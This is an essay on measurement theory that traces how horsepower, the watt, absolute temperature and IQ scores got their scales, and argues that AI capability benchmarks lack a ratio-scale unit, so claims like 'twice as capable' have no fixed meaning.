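# Why AI capability has no unit like the watt, and what psychometrics cannot supply

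## What a ratio scale is and what it allows one to say

People who build and study AI systems try to measure capability, meaning what a system can do, inferred from its success on tasks of a stated kind. Most of their numbers come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and researchers combine benchmark results into rankings, ratings and indexes. Engine power has a unit, the watt, and a 100-kilowatt motor has twice the power of a 50-kilowatt motor whoever measures them and whatever other motors are on the market. AI capability has no such unit that researchers generally accept. Neither does human intelligence, although psychologists have tested it for more than a century. An IQ score gives a person's distance from the average of a population, not an amount of ability.

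People still make claims in ratios, such as "this model is twice as capable as that one." It is easy to find a rule for assigning numbers that gives the first model double the number of the second, but the claim is meaningful only if every equally good rule gives the same ratio. If another equally good rule gives a ratio of 1.4, the doubling was a result of the numbering rather than a fact about the models. Measurement theory studies when relations among numbers match relations among things, and it has a standard way of determining which statements meet this condition.

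### Four kinds of scale

The standard way to classify scales comes from S. S. Stevens, a Harvard psychologist. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members disagreed about as much at the end as at the start. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed to stop arguing about the word "measurement" and to ask which changes to the numbers on a scale preserve all the information in them. These changes are called permissible transformations, and Stevens sorted scales into four types by which ones they allow.

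A nominal scale tolerates any relabelling, so long as different things keep different labels. The numbers on football shirts are the usual example.

An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be replaced with any others that preserve that order. For example, geologists rank minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any ten increasing numbers would convey the same information, because the ranking doesn't show how much harder one mineral is than the next.

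An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero. Multiplying every value by a positive constant and then adding any constant (x′ = ax + b, with a > 0) gives an equally valid scale. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a change of this kind (multiply by 9/5, add 32), as is converting dates from one calendar to another.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, and the only transformation it allows is multiplication by a constant, x′ = ax, as in converting inches to feet or kilograms to pounds. Stevens also classed counting as a ratio scale. He later gave counts their own name, "absolute" scales, because a count of eggs allows no transformation at all.

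The list runs from loose to strict, since a scale that holds more information can take fewer changes. One can therefore check a scale of unknown type by seeing which changes it can take. Multiplying every value by a constant is always allowed, because it only changes the size of the unit. Stevens took it as "proof positive" that a scale is not a ratio scale if one can also add a constant to every value and the scale still does everything it did before. If one can square the values without loss, it is not an interval scale either.

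### What a thermometer can and cannot tell

Temperature shows the difference, because people measure it on both interval and ratio scales. If a room warms from 10 °C to 20 °C, the number doubles. In Fahrenheit, the same change is from 50 to 68, a rise of 36%. In kelvins, it is from 283 to 293, a rise of 3.5%.

All three thermometers work correctly, and equal temperature intervals are equal on each of them. The step from 10 °C to 20 °C is as large as the step from 20 °C to 30 °C, and each is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. The ratios between readings differ, however, because people chose where to put zero on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. For the same reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes, an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as an object at 30 °C.

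The 3.5% is the figure with physical content. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and under the current definition, in BIPM's *SI unit* page on the kelvin (the BIPM is the international bureau of weights and measures), one kelvin corresponds to a fixed change in thermal energy, 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules. A room that is 3.5% warmer in kelvins has 3.5% more of that energy. The Rankine scale, which counts Fahrenheit-sized degrees from absolute zero, gives about 510 and 528 for the two temperatures, and so 3.5% again. Two ratio scales for the same quantity can differ by a factor and never by an offset, so they have to agree on every ratio. (Physicists needed well over a century of work on thermometers to get to such a scale.)

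### Units, zeros and equal steps

JCGM's *measurement unit*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines a unit as a quantity that people adopt by convention so that they can compare any other quantity of the same kind with it and express the ratio as a number. A power of 60 watts, for example, is sixty times one watt. A scale that gives only an order does not support such ratios, so it has no unit. ISO's *Quantities and units*, a chapter of the same vocabulary, states that ordinal quantities have no measurement units and that their differences and ratios have no physical meaning. Its examples include the Rockwell hardness of steel and the octane number of petrol, both of which engineers rely on daily.

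The degree Celsius is consistent with this because it is a unit of temperature difference, and differences have a true zero (no difference) even where the temperatures themselves do not. Stevens noted the same thing about time, where two hours are twice one hour although the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000.

A fair amount of this is convention. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, point out that the metre and the temperature scales began as agreements on familiar reference points, and they see no objection in principle to doing the same for cognitive capabilities. This seems right about the size of a unit, but agreeing on that size doesn't establish where zero is, or whether the fourth unit is as large as the first.

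The ratio between two measurements depends on where the scale puts zero. Adding b to every value changes the ratio x/y to (x + b)/(y + b). The values 20 and 10 have a ratio of 2, but adding 10 to both makes it 1.5, adding 80 makes it 1.11, and subtracting 9 makes it 11. Choosing b appropriately can produce any ratio above 1. The ratio is fixed only when zero stands for the absence of the quantity, though that state need not be reachable. Nobody has cooled anything to absolute zero, for example. Stevens thought that psychologists could usually do without a true zero, because the human attributes they measure are large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures are all far from absolute zero. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. That argument fits AI less well, because people want to compare current systems with programs that could do almost none of the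 same tasks.

The classic test of whether a scale has equal steps is to combine objects and see whether their numbers add. If we cut several rods to match the first and lay them end to end, the joints are equally spaced because the rods are the same length, and a plank as long as four of them is four rods long. On an equal-arm balance, two bodies that balance each other have equal weight. If we assign each a weight of 1, a body that balances both together weighs 2, and a body that balances the 2 and a 1 together weighs 3. Addition would be the wrong arithmetic for weight if a 2 and a 3 in one pan did not balance a 5, or if the order of loading mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that early measurement theorists proved that ordering and this kind of combining, when they meet certain conditions, are together enough to justify sums and ratios.

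Temperature fails the test directly, because pouring together two buckets of water at 20 °C gives a larger amount of water at 20 °C. AI capability has no accepted operation of this kind either. Two copies of a model can complete twice as many tasks in an hour, but a second copy may not help with a problem that is beyond the model.

One can also construct a scale without combining objects. Stevens claimed that with three suitably built balances one could make a set of standard weights without ever placing two of them in the same pan. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that one can sometimes get equal steps for two attributes from their joint effect on a third. With a gas, one varies temperature and pressure and records only which combinations give the larger volume. If this ordering satisfies certain conditions, it fixes additive scales for both temperature and pressure, without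 anyone adding one temperature to another. So the fact that abilities cannot be laid end to end does not rule out a ratio scale for them. There is an older dispute about whether mental abilities are quantities at all.

### A test score and the ability behind it

The number of questions a model answers correctly on a benchmark is a count with a true zero, so its ratios are meaningful. A model that answers 6 questions of 10 correctly has 1.5 times as many correct answers as a model that answers 4, but this ratio applies only to correct answers on that test.

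Suppose we treat the ratio of the scores as a ratio of ability, and that model A's six correct answers include all four of model B's. If we add ten questions so easy that both models get them all, the scores become 16 and 14, and A would be 1.14 times as good as B. If we instead drop the four questions that both models answered correctly from the original test, the scores become 2 and 0, and A would be infinitely better. Neither model has changed. Adding easy questions adds a constant to both scores, which a ratio scale does not allow, yet the longer test is no worse for finding out which model is better. B's zero on the shorter test also does not mean that B has zero ability.

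Differences between test scores are no more reliable than the zero point. Adding ten questions that A can just manage and B just cannot would widen the gap between them from 2 to 12. Measured progress also depends on whether one counts successes or errors. A model that goes from 98% to 99% correct has increased its successes by about 1% and halved its errors. Both figures are correct ratios of counts, but the counts alone are no basis for choosing one as the measure of progress.

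Stevens's later classification fits this. The version of his 1959 table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists counts under ratio scales and raw test scores under ordinal scales. It lists standard scores, which are distances from an average, under interval scales with a question mark.

Recent work on AI evaluation has taken up this distinction. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, separates an instrument's reading, such as a raw benchmark score, from a measurement's outcome, such as a capability inferred from that score with a statistical model. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should declare what a higher score is supposed to mean, because average accuracy and an estimate of underlying ability are different things and cannot be compared directly.

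### Which claims need which scale

Perrier has also applied Stevens's four types to AI. Labels for a model's architecture are nominal, and leaderboard ranks are ordinal. Perrier's interval example is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Training time, energy consumption and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) are on ratio scales, but these measure what goes into a system or how large it is. Perrier gives no example of a capability on a ratio scale.

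The same sorting works for the claims people make.

| Claim | Scale it needs | Changes of the numbers that the claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B use the same type of neural network" | Nominal | Any relabelling |
| "A is better than B"; "A outscored 90% of the people who took the test" | Ordinal | Any order-preserving change |
| "Progress is speeding up"; "this release was a bigger jump than the last one" | Interval | ax + b |
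| "A is ten times better than B"; "capability doubles every year" | Ratio | ax |

People most often overlook the third row, because "speeding up" sounds more modest than "ten times better". Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 40 on a scale that is only ordinal. The steps are 10 and then 20, so progress seems to be accelerating. Counting the doublings since the first model preserves the order but turns the scores into 0, 1 and 2, which makes progress look steady. Replacing each score x with 100 − 1000/x also preserves the order but turns the scores into 0, 50 and 75, which makes progress look like it is slowing down. On an ordinal scale all three sets of numbers are equally good, so the question of whether progress is speeding up has no answer.

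Averages have the same weakness. Suppose one laboratory has two models that score 10 and 40, and another has two that score 20 each. The first laboratory has the higher average on the original numbers, 25 to 20. The two tie when one counts doublings, and the second leads, 50 to 37.5, on the last set. Stevens held that, strictly, one should not take means on ordinal scales, though he admitted that psychologists did it constantly and often with fruitful results. Statisticians have objected to treating his scale types as rules. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software use the typology as a guide and ignore decades of criticism. Their complaint is about which analyses a person may run, and the ranking of the laboratories still changes when someone renumbers the scale.

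Even ranking models from better to worse on a single scale of capability requires transitivity, as Perrier points out. If A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Suppose the order from best to worst is A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. "Better on most tasks" is not transitive here, and no assignment of single numbers to the models can represent it. Comparisons between real models may be much closer to transitive, but this has to be checked against data. Where transitivity fails, one has to use either a separate scale for each kind of task or a partial order, in which some pairs of models have no ranking.

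Some researchers nevertheless claim ratio scales for AI. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) expresses models' abilities in bits, from zero upwards, and Romero and colleagues treat their human-referenced levels as ratio scales in Stevens's sense. Stevens's check applies to both proposals. If adding the same constant to every model's number would leave the scale as useful as before, then "twice as capable" has no more meaning on that scale than "twice as hot" has in Celsius.

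## How power and temperature got their units, 1702–1960

Power and temperature are both measured on ratio scales today, but they got there in opposite orders. Engineers could explain what "twice the power" meant before they had a standard unit, so they only had to agree on the unit's size. People had thermometers with numbered degrees for well over a century before anyone could explain what "twice the temperature" would mean.

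### Counting horses

In 1702 the English inventor Thomas Savery published *The Miner's Friend*, a prospectus for a steam pump that would lift water out of mines. Many mine owners did this work with horses, so Savery described his engine's output in horses too. Suppose an engine raised as much water as two horses working together, and the owner had to keep ten or twelve horses so that two were always at work. Savery then credited the engine with the labour of ten or twelve. (The extra animals took turns at resting, as the encyclopedia entry *Savery, Thomas* explains.)

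This was a sensible number to give a mine owner, who paid for the whole stable, but it is a worse measure of the engine because it depends on how much rest horses need. James Watt later counted only the horses in harness, and he would have rated the same engine at two. *Horse Power*, an entry in Ripley and Dana's nineteenth-century American encyclopedia, noted that Watt's horse worked eight hours a day while an engine can run for twenty-four. It said that anyone who wanted a real comparison with horses should multiply Watt's number by three, which would give six. The same engine could therefore be rated at 2, 6 or 10 to 12 horses for lifting the same amount of water.

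The history essay *Age of Invention Sweet on Savery* credits Savery with the idea of horsepower more than eighty years before Watt. Savery compared engines with horses but gave no figure for what one horse can do.

Later engineers tried to supply the figure in foot-pounds per minute, where a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot. John Desaguliers, who lectured and wrote on machines, estimated a horse's power at 44,000. John Smeaton, a leading English engineer of the next generation, estimated it at about 22,900, and Thomas Tredgold at 27,500. D'Aubuisson got 16,440 from average-sized horses that worked the hoists at the mines of Freiberg. The highest figure is 2.7 times the lowest.

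Ripley and Dana blamed the spread on differences between the horses, how people harnessed them, and speed, since a horse pulls with much less force when it walks faster. Working hours matter as well, so the engineers had no single "power of a horse" to agree on. According to *On Statics*, a horse walking at two and a half miles an hour can pull with a force of 200 pounds if it works for eight hours, and 240 pounds if it works for six. That pace is 220 feet a minute, so the horse delivers 44,000 foot-pounds a minute when it works eight hours (Desaguliers's figure) and 52,800 when it works six.

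### Smeaton's definition

They did agree on the arithmetic. Smeaton's *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind*, presented to the Royal Society in 1759, reported his experiments with model mills. Because the word "power" had caused disputes, he defined it as the weight raised multiplied by the height to which it can be raised in a given time. Two machines can be compared this way without a standard unit or a horse as a reference. If one raises twice the weight to the same height in the same time as the other, it has double the power. If it raises half the weight to double the height in the same time, the two have equal power. Smeaton limited the definition to slow or steady motion, because it takes extra effort to get a heavy object moving.

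One of his experiments also shows where zero is. Water drove a small wheel, which wound up a cord and lifted a pan of weights. Smeaton multiplied the weight in the pan by the number of turns a minute:

| Weight in the pan (pounds) | Turns a minute | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45 | 180 |
| 6 | 36¼ | 217½ |
| 8 | 30 | 240 |
| 10 | 22 | 220 |
| 11 | 16½ | 181½ |
| 12 | stopped | 0 |

With a 12-pound load, the wheel pushed but could not move it, so its power was zero. With no load, the wheel would spin fastest but lift nothing, so its power would again be zero. Unlike the zero of the Celsius scale, this zero did not depend on anyone's choice.

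Smeaton could also compare a stream's power with a machine's. In this experiment, 264.7 pounds of water a minute struck the wheel at the speed water gains by falling 15 inches. Multiplying the weight by the height gives 3,970. Allowing for friction, the wheel at its best could lift 9.375 pounds by 135 inches a minute, which gives 1,266, or about 32% of the water's power.

Smeaton calculated that a windmill with 30-foot sails should do the work of 18.3 men, or 3⅔ horses at five men to a horse. He had checked this at a mill that crushed rape seed. The wind turned the crushing stones seven times a minute, while two horses barely managed three and a half turns on the same stones, so the windmill did the work of a little over four horses. At five men to a horse, and with the output per man that Smeaton took from Desaguliers, a horse does 32,000 foot-pounds of work a minute. This is close to the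 figure Watt chose and well above the 22,900 that later writers attributed to Smeaton.

### Thirty-three thousand foot-pounds

Watt needed a figure for commercial reasons. He and his partner Matthew Boulton charged owners of older steam engines a third of what they saved on coal, but this didn't work for customers who used horses and had no coal bill to reduce. By 1781 much of the demand came from such customers. *Industrial Revolution*, a history of the firm's engines, quotes Boulton as writing that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad". In his notebook for 1782–3, Watt calculated the power needed to drive corn mills, cotton mills and mills for grinding logwood.

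The usual reconstruction of his horsepower figure starts with a horse that turns a mill by walking in a circle. The circle has a radius of 12 feet and the horse goes round 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute. One lap is 2π × 12 ≈ 75.4 feet, so the horse covers about 181 feet a minute, roughly two miles an hour. Watt judged that it pulled with a force of 180 pounds. Its power is then

180 × 2π × 12 × 2.4 ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds a minute,

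which Watt rounded up to 33,000.

The arithmetic is right, but the 180 pounds is doubtful. The magazine The Chronicle of the Horse, which gives the same numbers, says that Watt settled on this force "for reasons less clear". The result depends heavily on the force assumed. At the same walking pace, a pull of 127 pounds would give Smeaton's 22,900, and 243 pounds would give Desaguliers's 44,000.

Other accounts differ on where the figure came from. In one, Watt found by experiment in 1782 that a brewery horse could produce 32,400 foot-pounds a minute, and he and Boulton made it 33,000 the next year. But the mill-horse calculation also gives 32,400 (180 × 180) if the walking speed is rounded to 180 feet a minute, so the "experiment" and the calculation may be the same thing. The Evening Post (1937), a New Zealand newspaper, traced another version to Watt's scrapbook in Birmingham. In that version,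 Watt started from 22,000 for an average cart horse, relying on the experience of a millwright named Wrigley, and added half so that buyers would get good value, which gives exactly 33,000. Someone may also have made up this story to connect two well-known numbers, because Ripley and Dana attribute the estimate of 22,000 to Smeaton.

The unit is the same whichever account is true. One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, a force times a distance divided by a time, so engineers can test an engine against it without a horse. The horses only suggested a convenient size for the unit. A real horse can therefore produce more or less than one horsepower. Measurements at the Iowa State Fair in 1925 put the peak at 14.9 horsepower for a few seconds, and in 2023 engineers recorded 5.7 from a horse on a modified dynamometer (a power-measuring machine). In sustained work a horse delivers about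 1. Nobody adjusted the unit after these results. If a horsepower had meant the output of the average working horse, breeding stronger horses would have lowered every engine's rating even though the engines were unchanged.

Commercial Motor's *Mechanical Horse-Power* pointed out in 1906 that Boulton and Watt could arrive at a figure for one horsepower fairly easily, but had no instrument for measuring how many an engine delivered. Instead, they used a formula that multiplied the area of the piston by an assumed steam pressure of 7 pounds per square inch and an assumed piston speed that depended only on the length of the stroke, then divided by 33,000. People called the result "nominal horsepower".

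The instrument they lacked was the indicator, which records the pressure in the cylinder as the piston moves. From the resulting graph, an engineer can calculate the work done in each stroke. The horsepower calculated this way could be far from the nominal figure. HMS Dee, a British warship, had a nominal 200 horsepower and an indicated 272, but HMS Penelope had a nominal 600 and an indicated 4,703. Nominal horsepower had the right units on paper, but it failed even as an ordinal scale for these ships, because HMS Hector, with a nominal 800, had an indicated 3,256, well below Penelope.

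An indicator and a brake on the engine's shaft also give different readings, but in this case engineers know that friction in the engine causes the difference. The indicator measures power inside the cylinder, and the brake measures the power that reaches the shaft.

### From the horse to the watt

Horsepower was at first a unit for machines that lift, push or turn, and heat was measured separately. *The steam engine*, a nineteenth-century treatise, begins by listing its measures. It gives temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, heat as the number of degrees by which it would warm a given quantity of water, and mechanical power in horsepower "as settled by Watt".

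In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned paddles in a container of water, and the stirring warmed the water slightly. By 1850 he put the work needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit at 772 foot-pounds (the modern value is about 778). Joule and others also developed the principle of conservation of energy, which holds that energy can change form but is not lost. Together, this principle and Joule's measurement put the work of a mill, the heat of a furnace and the output of a battery on one scale.

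One horsepower is 1,980,000 foot-pounds an hour. A British thermal unit is about 778 foot-pounds, so one horsepower is also about 2,545 British thermal units an hour, the figure given in Purdue University's *What Is A Horsepower* (2021). The same conversion addresses Ripley and Dana's complaint that an engine's horsepower has no reference to the fuel it burns. In 1876, engineers at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia tested the best steam engines of the day, which used on average 30 pounds of steam an hour for each horsepower they delivered. Making steam at that rate takes about 9,800 watts of heat, and one horsepower is about 746 watts, so the engines turned less than 8% of the heat into work.

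The watt came from the electrical industry. William Siemens, an engineer and manufacturer, proposed it in 1882 in his presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. He defined it as the power of a current of one ampere driven by one volt, named it after Watt, and gave the horsepower as 746 watts. The British Association had already defined the volt and the ampere from metric units of length, mass and time, so one watt of electrical power equalled one joule of mechanical work per second. In modern terms, that is a force of one newton acting over one metre each second, the same kind of product as Smeaton's weight times height.

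An international congress of electricians adopted the watt in Paris in 1889. In 1908 a conference in London tied the electrical units to standards that laboratories could reproduce, such as the amount of silver that a current deposits from a solution. The resulting "international watt" was about 0.02% larger than the mechanical one. Metrologists could detect such a small error because the two definitions were supposed to describe the same quantity. In 1948 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the treaty body for units, returned to the mechanical definition, and in 1960 it included the watt in the new International System of Units (SI).

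### Thermometers that disagreed

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the history of temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, meaning conditions that always have the same temperature, but several they tried were not constant. Isaac Newton and Daniel Fahrenheit both used the heat of the human body as one of theirs. Boiling water was better, but its temperature still varied. George Adams, an eighteenth-century instrument maker, marked two boiling points on a thermometer, 204 °F where water begins to boil and 212 °F where it boils vehemently. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended using the steam above the water, which gives a steadier reading.

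Even with good fixed points, makers had to divide the space between them. The obvious method is to mark 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, then divide the distance into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for each degree. In a comparison that Chang reproduces, when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads 44 and one filled with water reads 26, though all three agree at 0 and 100. To find out which liquid expands evenly, one has to know the true temperature in between, which requires a thermometer that is already correct.

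Jean-André De Luc tried to break this circle in the eighteenth century by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture whose true temperature is 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to the values he calculated. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming, which nobody could check without a trustworthy thermometer.

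In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made a more modest demand, that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. He reasoned that a type couldn't be right otherwise. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, where instruments made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed much more closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities. Chang admires how little Regnault had to assume. But agreement doesn't prove that the degrees are equal, because the thermometers could all distort the scale in the same way.

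### Kelvin's two scales

In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that referred to no particular liquid or gas. He based it on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which do work as heat flows from a high temperature to a lower one. For an ideal engine, the work from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine is made of. Thomson therefore defined the degree so that a given amount of heat, passing down by one degree, would yield the same work anywhere on the scale.

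This gave a meaning to "equal steps", but the scale had no lowest point. The coldest possible state was infinitely many degrees down, so there was no zero to start ratios from. In 1854 Thomson, now working with Joule, used a different rule. If an ideal engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives off heat Q₂ at temperature T₂, then

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂.

An ideal engine running between the boiling and freezing points of water gives off 1,000 joules of heat for every 1,366 it takes in, and turns the other 366 into work. The absolute temperature scale sets the ratio of the two temperatures equal to the ratio of these two amounts of heat, so boiling water is 1.366 times as hot as freezing water. Zero is the cold-side temperature at which the engine would give off no heat.

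Apart from the choice of unit and starting point, the 1848 scale is the logarithm of the 1854 scale, so equal differences on the first are equal ratios on the second. Both put all temperatures in the same order and neither depends on a particular substance, so the laws of heat alone don't make one of them correct. Someone has to state what stays equal before "equal steps" of temperature has a meaning. Thomson and Joule preferred the 1854 scale partly because it agreed closely with existing air thermometers.

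Nobody can build an ideal engine, so the new scale still needed instruments. Thomson and Joule forced gases through a porous plug and measured how much their temperature changed, which showed how far real gases depart from an ideal one. Physicists could then correct gas thermometers to give absolute temperatures. In 1954 the General Conference defined the size of the degree by setting the triple point of water, where ice, liquid water and vapour exist together, at exactly 273.16 kelvins. One fixed point was enough because theory already supplied the zero, whereas the Celsius scale had needed two. The SI included both this unit and the watt in 1960.

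### Four conditions for a unit

The two histories suggest four conditions that a measure has to meet before people can use it as they use the watt.

1. **A definition that needs no particular population.** One must be able to state what the unit is without pointing to a group of horses, people or machines whose members may change. Savery's count fails this, because the answer depends on the animals and on how the owner rests them. In the case of temperature, human bodies and particular liquids played the part of the horses.
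2. **A true zero.** Zero has to stand for none of the quantity, as it does when Smeaton's wheel stops. Thomson's 1848 scale meets the first condition and fails this one.
3. **A test that equal steps are equal.** With power the test is direct, since raising a second 33,000 pounds by a foot takes as much work as raising the first. With temperature, physicists had to go through heat and work, which do add up.
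4. **Agreement between different instruments.** Instruments that work in different ways should give the same value, or differ by an amount that someone can explain and correct. The brake and the indicator meet this condition, and nominal horsepower doesn't.

The size of the unit is not on the list because Watt could have chosen 22,000 or 44,000 foot-pounds per minute without changing any ratio.

Smeaton's 1759 definition of power met the first three conditions, and only the fourth required better instruments. Temperature met the conditions late. Thermometers had been in use for about two centuries when Thomson defined temperature independently of any particular substance in 1848 and gave it a scale with a true zero in 1854. The corrections to gas thermometers came later still. Before Thomson's work, people could use thermometers to tell that one day was warmer than another and to repeat an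 experiment at the same reading, but they could not say how many times hotter one thing was than another.

### From engines to minds

In *Unbridled mental power*, a one-page essay for the units column of *Nature Physics*, Hernández-Orallo (2019) applies the history of horsepower to minds. He argues that AI is set to rival the human mind as the engine rivalled the horse, so people need a way to compare the cognitive performance of AI and humans. The essay considers how to quantify cognitive power the way engineers equated other sources of power to horses. It cites his own work and that of Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, whose theories underlie later proposals to measure intelligence in bits.

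Savery described his engine in horses because his customers owned horses, and for much the same reason people describe AI systems by the human work they can do. Encouragingly, a unit first defined by a living creature can later be defined without it. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already called for something similar, a test that would suit any biological or artificial system.

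The analogy between horsepower and "mindpower" is weak because Watt only had to choose a number for a quantity that was already defined. Smeaton had published the definition of power 24 years before Boulton and Watt settled on 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, and engineers who disagreed about how much power a horse had all multiplied a force by a distance and divided by a time. Cognitive work has no accepted formula of this kind. If people agreed that an average adult has a mindpower of 1, they would have a reference point but still wouldn't know what a system with a mindpower of 2 can do.

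Mechanical work also allows force to be exchanged for distance, and cognitive work may allow no similar exchange. With the right gears or levers, an engine that can raise 100 pounds by 10 feet in a minute can also raise 1,000 pounds by one foot in the same time, apart from friction. That is why one number can describe an engine that pumps water, crushes seed or grinds corn. Nobody knows how to convert skill at translation into skill at geometry. A single number for cognitive power might still exist, but researchers would have to show that performance on different tasks can be exchanged in a similar way.

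Temperature may be the closer precedent. Scientists had instruments that ranked temperatures in roughly the same order but gave different sizes for the intervals between them, and no definition could settle which was right. More careful thermometers reduced the differences, but the ratio scale came from a theory that related temperature to heat and work, which people could already measure in units. To build a similar scale for mental ability, researchers would have to find quantities that could serve the same purpose as heat and work.

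## How IQ became a distance from the average, 1905–1960

Intelligence tests, like thermometers, came into use before anyone had a unit for what they measured. In 1904 the authorities in Paris wanted to identify schoolchildren who needed special teaching, and the psychologist Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon set out to develop a reliable method. Their first scale, in 1905, had thirty short tasks in order of difficulty. The first was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and the last was to explain differences such as the one between esteem and affection.

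Binet (1905), in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, admitted that his scale did not strictly measure intelligence, because intellectual qualities "are not superposable". We cannot lay one child's judgment alongside another's, as we would two rods to compare their lengths. The scale ranked children from lower to higher, and Binet thought that for practical purposes this was as good as a measure.

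### Mental age

In 1908 Binet and Simon grouped the tasks by age so that they could express a child's level in years. A child with a mental age of eight does about as well as ordinary eight-year-olds. They assigned a task to an age if roughly 65 to 75% of children that age could do it. In *The Mental Age Of Americans* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that Binet could as easily have chosen a percentage that made a tenth of all children "backward", or half.

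Children rarely passed every task up to one age and failed every task beyond it, so Binet and Simon also needed a rule for adding up the results. In one of their examples, nine-year-old Jean fails two tasks for his own age, which puts him at the level of eight. Five passes above a child's level earn an extra year, and Jean passes three tasks at nine and three at ten, so he ends up at nine. Binet and Simon warned that any such rule was arbitrary and that a different one could give quite different results.

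The first norms came from very few children. In her preface to Binet and Simon's *A Method of Measuring the Development of the Intelligence of Young Children* (1913), the translator Clara Town reports ten children for each of the younger ages and fifteen for each of the older ones. These Paris norms fit Californian children poorly. Lewis Terman of Stanford University tested about 1,000 children in California, and rearranged and rescored the tasks three times before the average child of each age scored at that age. He published the revised test, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916.

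### A quotient of two ages

A two-year delay in mental age is more serious at age four than at age twelve. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern therefore divided mental age by actual age, where Binet had taken the difference. With that delay, a four-year-old gets 2/4 = 0.50 and a twelve-year-old gets 10/12 = 0.83. Kovacs and Pléh (2023), in *William Stern*, agree that the ratio better indicates how a child is developing relative to other children. American psychologists, including Terman, multiplied the ratio by 100 to get the original intelligence quotient, or IQ.

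The quotient divides one number of years by another, so it looks like a ratio scale. However, zero years means birth, and nobody has shown that intelligence is zero at birth. A two-year-old who performs like an average three-year-old has an IQ of 150. If we count both ages from conception, nine months earlier, the same child has an IQ of 100 × 3.75/2.75, or about 136. Psychologists could have classified children about as well with either starting point, so by Stevens's check the quotient isn't a ratio scale of intelligence.

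The years of mental age aren't equal steps of ability either. Stern wrote in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that the age levels are equally far apart only by the calendar. He thought it meaningless to compare how much children gain between ten and eleven with how much they gain between six and seven. He considered treating the steps as equal a "methodical device", useful for seeing whether one child was developing faster or slower than the rest.

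The quotient failed for adults because mental age stops rising while actual age keeps increasing. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* gives the example of a six-year-old who scores like an average eight-year-old and so has an IQ of 133. But from adolescence on, the average scores of successive ages get closer together. On Terman's test, the average adult had a mental age of about 16. A person who kept giving the same answers at that level would have an IQ of 100 at age 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64.

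Terman kept adult IQs stable by counting every adult as 16 years old, but this also capped them. Someone who passed every task on the 1916 test had a mental age of 19 years and 6 months, so no adult could have an IQ above 122 (19.5/16 × 100). That mental age also wasn't the average performance of any age group. Terman had given each of the hardest tasks a value of five or six months, and he justified these values by noting that they made ordinary adults score at the "average adult" level.

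It was also unclear which age to divide by for adults. Decroly reported in *At what Age does Intelligence cease to Develop?* that American group tests showed no growth after 13 or 14, while Cyril Burt in London had devised tests for children of 16. An adult with a mental age of 16 has an IQ of 100 if the divisor is 16, and 114 if it is 14.

This confusion led several writers to announce, after the US Army tested its recruits in the First World War, that the average American adult had a mental age of only about fourteen. Lippmann said this was like claiming that the average mile is three quarters of a mile long, since the average adult's ability can't be below the average for adults. The claim could arise only because the standard came from people other than the recruits. Terman based his adult norms on 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 adolescent delinquents and 50 high-school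 students.

Even among children, the same IQ could mean different things at different ages. In the 1937 edition of the Stanford-Binet, the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, was about 13 points at age six and about 20 at age twelve. A child who stayed two standard deviations above the average would have gone from an IQ of 126 at six to 140 at twelve without moving up relative to other children.

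### Wechsler's deviation score

In 1939 David Wechsler, a psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, published a test for adults that did not use mental age. He compared each person with a norm group, a sample of people of about the same age, and calculated a deviation score. This score is the person's distance from the group's average, measured in units of the group's spread. He set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which made the new scores look much like the old ones. The Stanford-Binet changed to deviation scores in 1960, with a standard deviation of 16. People still call the result a quotient, although it is no longer calculated by dividing one age by another.

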